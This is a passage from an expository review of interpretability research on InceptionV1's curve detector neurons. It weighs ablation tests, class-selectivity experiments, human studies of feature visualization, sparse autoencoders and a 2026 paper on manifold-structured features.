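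A match on drawn curves also cannot show that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm. Two sets of weights can respond identically to drawn arcs but differently to photographs of fur, so the comparison would miss any extra trigger in the real neurons that the drawings did not include. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah cited the rewritten circuit as a success but warned that unknown behaviors remain possible as long as researchers do not understand superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

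### A demand for tests of function

A separate question is whether the network depends on the ten neurons. In October 2020, between the publication of *Zoom In* and *Curve Circuits*, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. In their view, finding a neuron with some property is a weak result, because the property may not affect what the network does. They wanted researchers to predict how changing a particular part of the network would affect its output, and to say in advance which result would prove them wrong.

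Their model of a strong hypothesis happens to use curves. If the network needs individual curve neurons to reach its best accuracy, then switching them off should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the neurons most selective for curves should cause the greatest loss. The competing hypothesis is that the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons. To test it, a researcher would find a direction v, meaning a weighted combination of neurons that represents curves, and remove it from the layer's activations a:

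a′ = a − (a · v) v

where v has length 1. Ablating a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. If removing the combined direction hurts accuracy on round objects more than removing single neurons does, the spread-out representation matters more. This half of the test has become more relevant since Gorton found curve features in combinations of neurons.

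Measuring the loss on round objects, and not only on the whole dataset, is important because the damage may be concentrated there. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, for example, removing a bed-selective neuron lowered a place-recognition network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4% but badly hurt its recognition of bed-related categories.

A drop in accuracy on clocks and wheels would be evidence that later layers use the neurons as curve detectors. If accuracy stayed the same, the neurons might still detect curves, because the double-curve detectors in mixed3b could make up for the loss, or the network could recognize a clock by its numerals. Leavitt and Morcos's test therefore concerns the neurons' importance, which the OpenAI group's four claims about them don't cover.

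### The class-selectivity experiment

Leavitt and Morcos had their own evidence that a conspicuous property of neurons can be unnecessary. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they did not ablate neurons but changed the training itself, so that networks learned more or less class selectivity from the start. The quantity that training minimized was

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity

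where the selectivity of each neuron is the index from 0 to 1 that Morcos and colleagues had used earlier. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table gives the main results for negative α.

| Network and images | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
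| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | down about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 10 | down about 1% |

When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, ResNet18's accuracy fell with even the smallest reward they tried, and dropped to about 25% at α = 5. To check whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of them, they searched for the most class-selective combination in each layer. Its selectivity generally fell too. They concluded that networks don't need class-selective neurons to classify images well.

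This is strong evidence about class selectivity, but it has little bearing on curve detectors. Suppose a perfect curve detector has a mean activity of 30 on clocks, the category that activates it most, and averages 20 across the other categories. Its class selectivity index is (30 − 20) / (30 + 20) = 0.2, which is below even the 0.22 average of the most accurate ResNet18 networks. A penalty on class selectivity would therefore create little pressure to remove such a neuron during training. Leavitt and Morcos distinguish class selectivity from orientation selectivity, which they call far less abstract. The equivalent experiment for curves would penalize neurons for responding differently to arcs of different orientations and measure the effect on accuracy.

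### Editing the circuit

Olah and colleagues had already argued in March 2020 that claims about circuits are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. In the curve circuit, for example, if the negative weights from opposing early curves became positive, an arch detector should start to respond to upside-down arches as well. Olah and colleagues conceded that this rigor limits scope, since claims about a small circuit cover much less than claims about the behavior of the whole network.

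Olah reported in a 2020 talk that when the group removed a detector of right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is the kind of evidence Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but it concerns a different circuit from the curve detectors.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reports secondhand in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the OpenAI group inserted its hand-coded curve neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. If so, the hand-written algorithm can do much of what the real neurons do on photographs, which would be considerably stronger evidence than a match on drawings. Nanda gives no figures and warns that the post may contain errors because image models are outside his expertise. The summary of *Curve Circuits* mentions only the comparison on drawn curves.

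Nanda's own list includes the question of how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover, especially if they handle color. Nanda also proposes applying causal scrubbing to the curve circuit, which means replacing the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, then checking whether the behavior stays the same. If the curve detectors kept their responses when the inputs through their small weights came from unrelated photographs, those weights would matter little. Nanda expects this to be difficult, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for image models than for language models.

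## Doubts about optimized images and single neurons, 2020 to 2026

*Feature Visualization* claimed that optimization "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." The OpenAI group relied on the same reasoning when it argued that curves cause the ten neurons to fire. If this reasoning is sound, people who have seen a neuron's optimized images should predict its behavior better than people who have seen only photographs, where curves appear alongside tick marks and shine. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this prediction twice.

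### What people learn from optimized images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two photographs strongly excited a neuron. One photograph came from the top of the neuron's range and the other from the bottom. As a guide, participants saw nine images that drove the neuron's value very high and nine that drove it very low. These were either optimized images or other photographs. Ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, judged 45 neurons from across InceptionV1. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without a guide, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, the gap was wider under the same conditions, with 72% correct using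 optimized images and 91% using photographs.

The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs from the same extremes. Participants could also succeed without knowing what made the unit respond. For example, someone who believed that 3b:379 detects clocks would correctly pick the clock.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants then picked the copy they thought still excited the neuron more. The study included more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowdsourced participants, each of whom saw only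 one kind of guide.

Participants were right about 67% of the time with optimized images, 66% to 67% with various kinds of photographs, and 60% with no guide. A rule that ignores the neuron and always keeps the more varied part of the picture visible scored 63%. Optimized images helped a little, but had no detectable advantage over photographs in the task where knowledge of causes should have mattered most.

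Neither study provides much evidence about the curve detectors. Layers like mixed3b run filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and most of the curve detectors are in the branch with five-by-five filters. Borowski and colleagues tested one mixed3b neuron from that branch, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested none. Scores also varied widely from neuron to neuron. The covering square was 90 pixels wide, so on a clock it would hide a long stretch of the rim and the numerals beside it. The square's straight edges and corners might also excite a curve detector slightly. A more precise test would cover only the rim or only the numerals.

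Both studies also measured what people infer from a picture, which depends on how easy the picture is to interpret. An optimized image of an arc is much easier to name than most of the images these participants saw.

The first study's finding about activation strength is more relevant to curves. The optimized images almost always activated neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, even though the photographs came from the extremes of the neurons' activation range. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at the photographs' level, the images had little color contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. They checked this on nine neurons, none from the curve neurons' branch. If the curve neurons behave similarly, the clear arcs in their optimized images reflect activations that photographs rarely or never produce.

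### Can optimized images be wrong?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that it processed photographs and optimized images by different routes. Feature visualization of the altered network's output neurons produced whatever pictures the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

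This shows that optimized images can be unrelated to a neuron's behavior on photographs. It does not show that they are unrelated in the network the OpenAI group studied, which nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also checked an ordinary InceptionV1. They took output neurons, whose correct meaning is known (one for each category), and compared the activity that optimized images and photographs caused in every layer. Their similarity score was

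score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_opt is the correlation between the activity for a category's photographs and for its optimized image, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different categories. Suppose two airplane photographs correlate at 0.50, an airplane and a cat at 0.30, and an airplane and the optimized airplane at 0.32. The score is then 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1, so the optimized airplane is hardly more like an airplane than a cat is.

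The real scores were near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

Mixed3b is among the layers with low scores, but the images in this test were optimized for categories such as "airplane", not for curves. An image can excite the airplane output without having the edges and colors of an airplane photograph, and the researchers accept that such low-level differences are harmless in themselves. The equivalent test for 3b:379 would compare how the four layers below it respond to its optimized image and to photographs of curves. There is less room for the optimized image to excite 3b:379 by a separate route, because every image must act through the same weights from mixed3a, and the largest of those weights come from early curve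 and line detectors. The many small weights still leave some room for a separate route.

The third argument in *Don't trust your eyes* is mathematical. Suppose we know the image that excites a neuron most, the image that excites it least, and the neuron's values for both, rescaled to 1 and 0. If we guessed 0.5 for every other image, we would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because neural network functions with the same extremes can differ on other images. For example, two neurons could respond most to the same arc and least to the same opposing arc, while only one of them also gives 0.95 for cat faces.

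The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how likely such a neuron is. It also assumes that we know only the extremes. The OpenAI group had sampled photographs across the whole range of 3b:379's activations, which is the right response to this problem, but a sample can still miss a second trigger. If one accounted for 1% of the photographs at some level of activation, a random sample of 100 from that level would miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

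So the optimized images support a narrower claim than the one the OpenAI group drew from them. They show that an image of a curve is enough to make these neurons fire strongly, and the drawn arcs show this without the added colors and perpendicular lines. They do not show that curves are what makes the neurons fire on photographs, so that part of the causal claim has to rest on attribution and the weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods.

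### Curve detectors between the neurons

The other line of criticism accepts that the ten neurons respond to curves but questions whether single neurons are the right things to study. The obvious difficulty is the double-curve neurons, which could be a sign of superposition. Suppose neuron P fires for curves at 30 and 150 degrees, and neuron Q for curves at 150 and 270 degrees. If only P fires, the curve is at 30 degrees; if only Q fires, it is at 270; and if both fire, it is at 150. The two neurons would distinguish three orientations, but neither would look like a detector for a single orientation.

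Gorton looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction (a fixed combination of neurons), each f is the strength of that feature in the image, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the f's, so that few features are active at once. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were neurons in its input.

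When Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect. The double-curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into a detector for each of its two curves and a leftover double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the suspicion was right.

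Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents chosen examples without a systematic count. The main autoencoder for mixed3b took input only from the branch with five-by-five filters, because Gorton assumed each feature would stay within one branch. Later experiments on the whole layer suggested that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the problem is smaller for them than for most features, but some curve features may still be missing. Gorton also identified features mainly from photographs and optimized images, so doubts about feature visualization apply to these features as well as to neurons.

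Another reason for caution is that the number of curve features may depend on the autoencoder's size. Suppose the layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. With ten evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is 18 degrees from the nearest one, and the approximation misses 9.5% of the point's squared length (sin² 18°). With twenty directions, the worst case falls to 2.4%. An autoencoder with spare capacity can therefore keep reducing its error by adding curve detectors, even if the network contains just one circle.

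### One structure for all orientations

*Structuring Sparsity*, a June 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire that Cammarata coauthored, argues that this is what happened. It builds on a model from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026). In that model, an activation is the sum of a few points, each on a different manifold, meaning a continuous curved set of activation patterns. For curves, position along the manifold would correspond to orientation.

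The method replaces single directions with blocks of directions. It keeps only the blocks with the largest total activity, but the directions within an active block can combine freely. In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, including the gaps.

To see how the block represents orientation, the researchers turned a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's response into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first mode varies like cos(θ), where θ is the curve's orientation. It changes sign when the curve turns 180 degrees, so it distinguishes a curve from its opposite. The second varies like cos(2θ), which repeats every 180 degrees and so has the same value for both curves. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's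 response.

Adding such waves can produce a narrow detector. The sum cos(θ) + cos(2θ) + cos(3θ) is 3 at 0 degrees, about 0.8 at 36 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees. With a suitable bias and a ReLU, a neuron that computes this sum would fire only for curves near 0 degrees. In this sense, each of the ten neurons could be a partial reading of the larger structure. A neuron that gave most weight to the second mode would respond to two opposite curves, and *Structuring Sparsity* uses this to explain families of curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees. The paper does not test whether 3b:359 is similarly an imprecise reading of one variable rather than a mixture of two features.

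Because enough Fourier modes can describe any response, including noise, the researchers also ran a null test. They gave the block an artificial input containing only the first mode, then the same input plus random noise in place of everything the first mode left out. The table shows the percentage of variance in each mode.

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
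| Block's response to curves | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First mode only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger than noise would produce, and stronger still in the network's raw response, so they are clearly not artifacts of the method.

But the test does not compare the block with the obvious alternative, a set of separate, narrowly tuned neurons. Suppose each neuron's response falls linearly from its peak to zero at 60 degrees on either side. The first three modes would then hold about 55%, 31% and 11% of the variance in the neurons' joint activity, which is not far from the measured figures. The joint activity would also trace a closed loop as the curve turned, because each neuron's response would fade gradually as the next one's grew. The 2020 account therefore already predicts a loop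 with several modes. The block adds coverage of the gaps and a single description of the activity spread across the neurons.

*Structuring Sparsity* calls the existence of many autoencoder features an artifact of the tool. This is plausible for Gorton's features, whose number the researcher can change, but less convincing for the neurons, which training produced before anyone applied an autoencoder. The network also applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, so individual neurons affect what the next layer receives, whereas a block's directions can rotate among themselves without changing what the block represents. The two descriptions are partly compatible. In Goodfire's experiments on synthetic data, a group of ordinary autoencoder features could jointly reconstruct a manifold that none of them covered alone.

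The main consequence for purity is that a single neuron's output is ambiguous even if only curves excite it. A moderate value of 3b:379 could mean a faint curve at its preferred orientation or a clear curve at a somewhat different one, and telling which requires the outputs of neighboring neurons. This does not contradict the 2020 claim, which was only about whether unrelated stimuli also excite the neuron. The close match between some of Gorton's features and the known neurons mildly supports that claim, though Gorton showed the match only on drawn curves. The family claim changes more, because mixed3b as a whole apparently does cover every orientation, with help from neurons that look polysemantic individually.

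It is still unclear whether InceptionV1 uses the curve block as a unit. *Structuring Sparsity* describes its analysis up to that point as "purely statistical", and its experiments on changing a block's activity used SDXL, an image generator. But the block is a concrete candidate for the spread-out representation in the ablation test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed.
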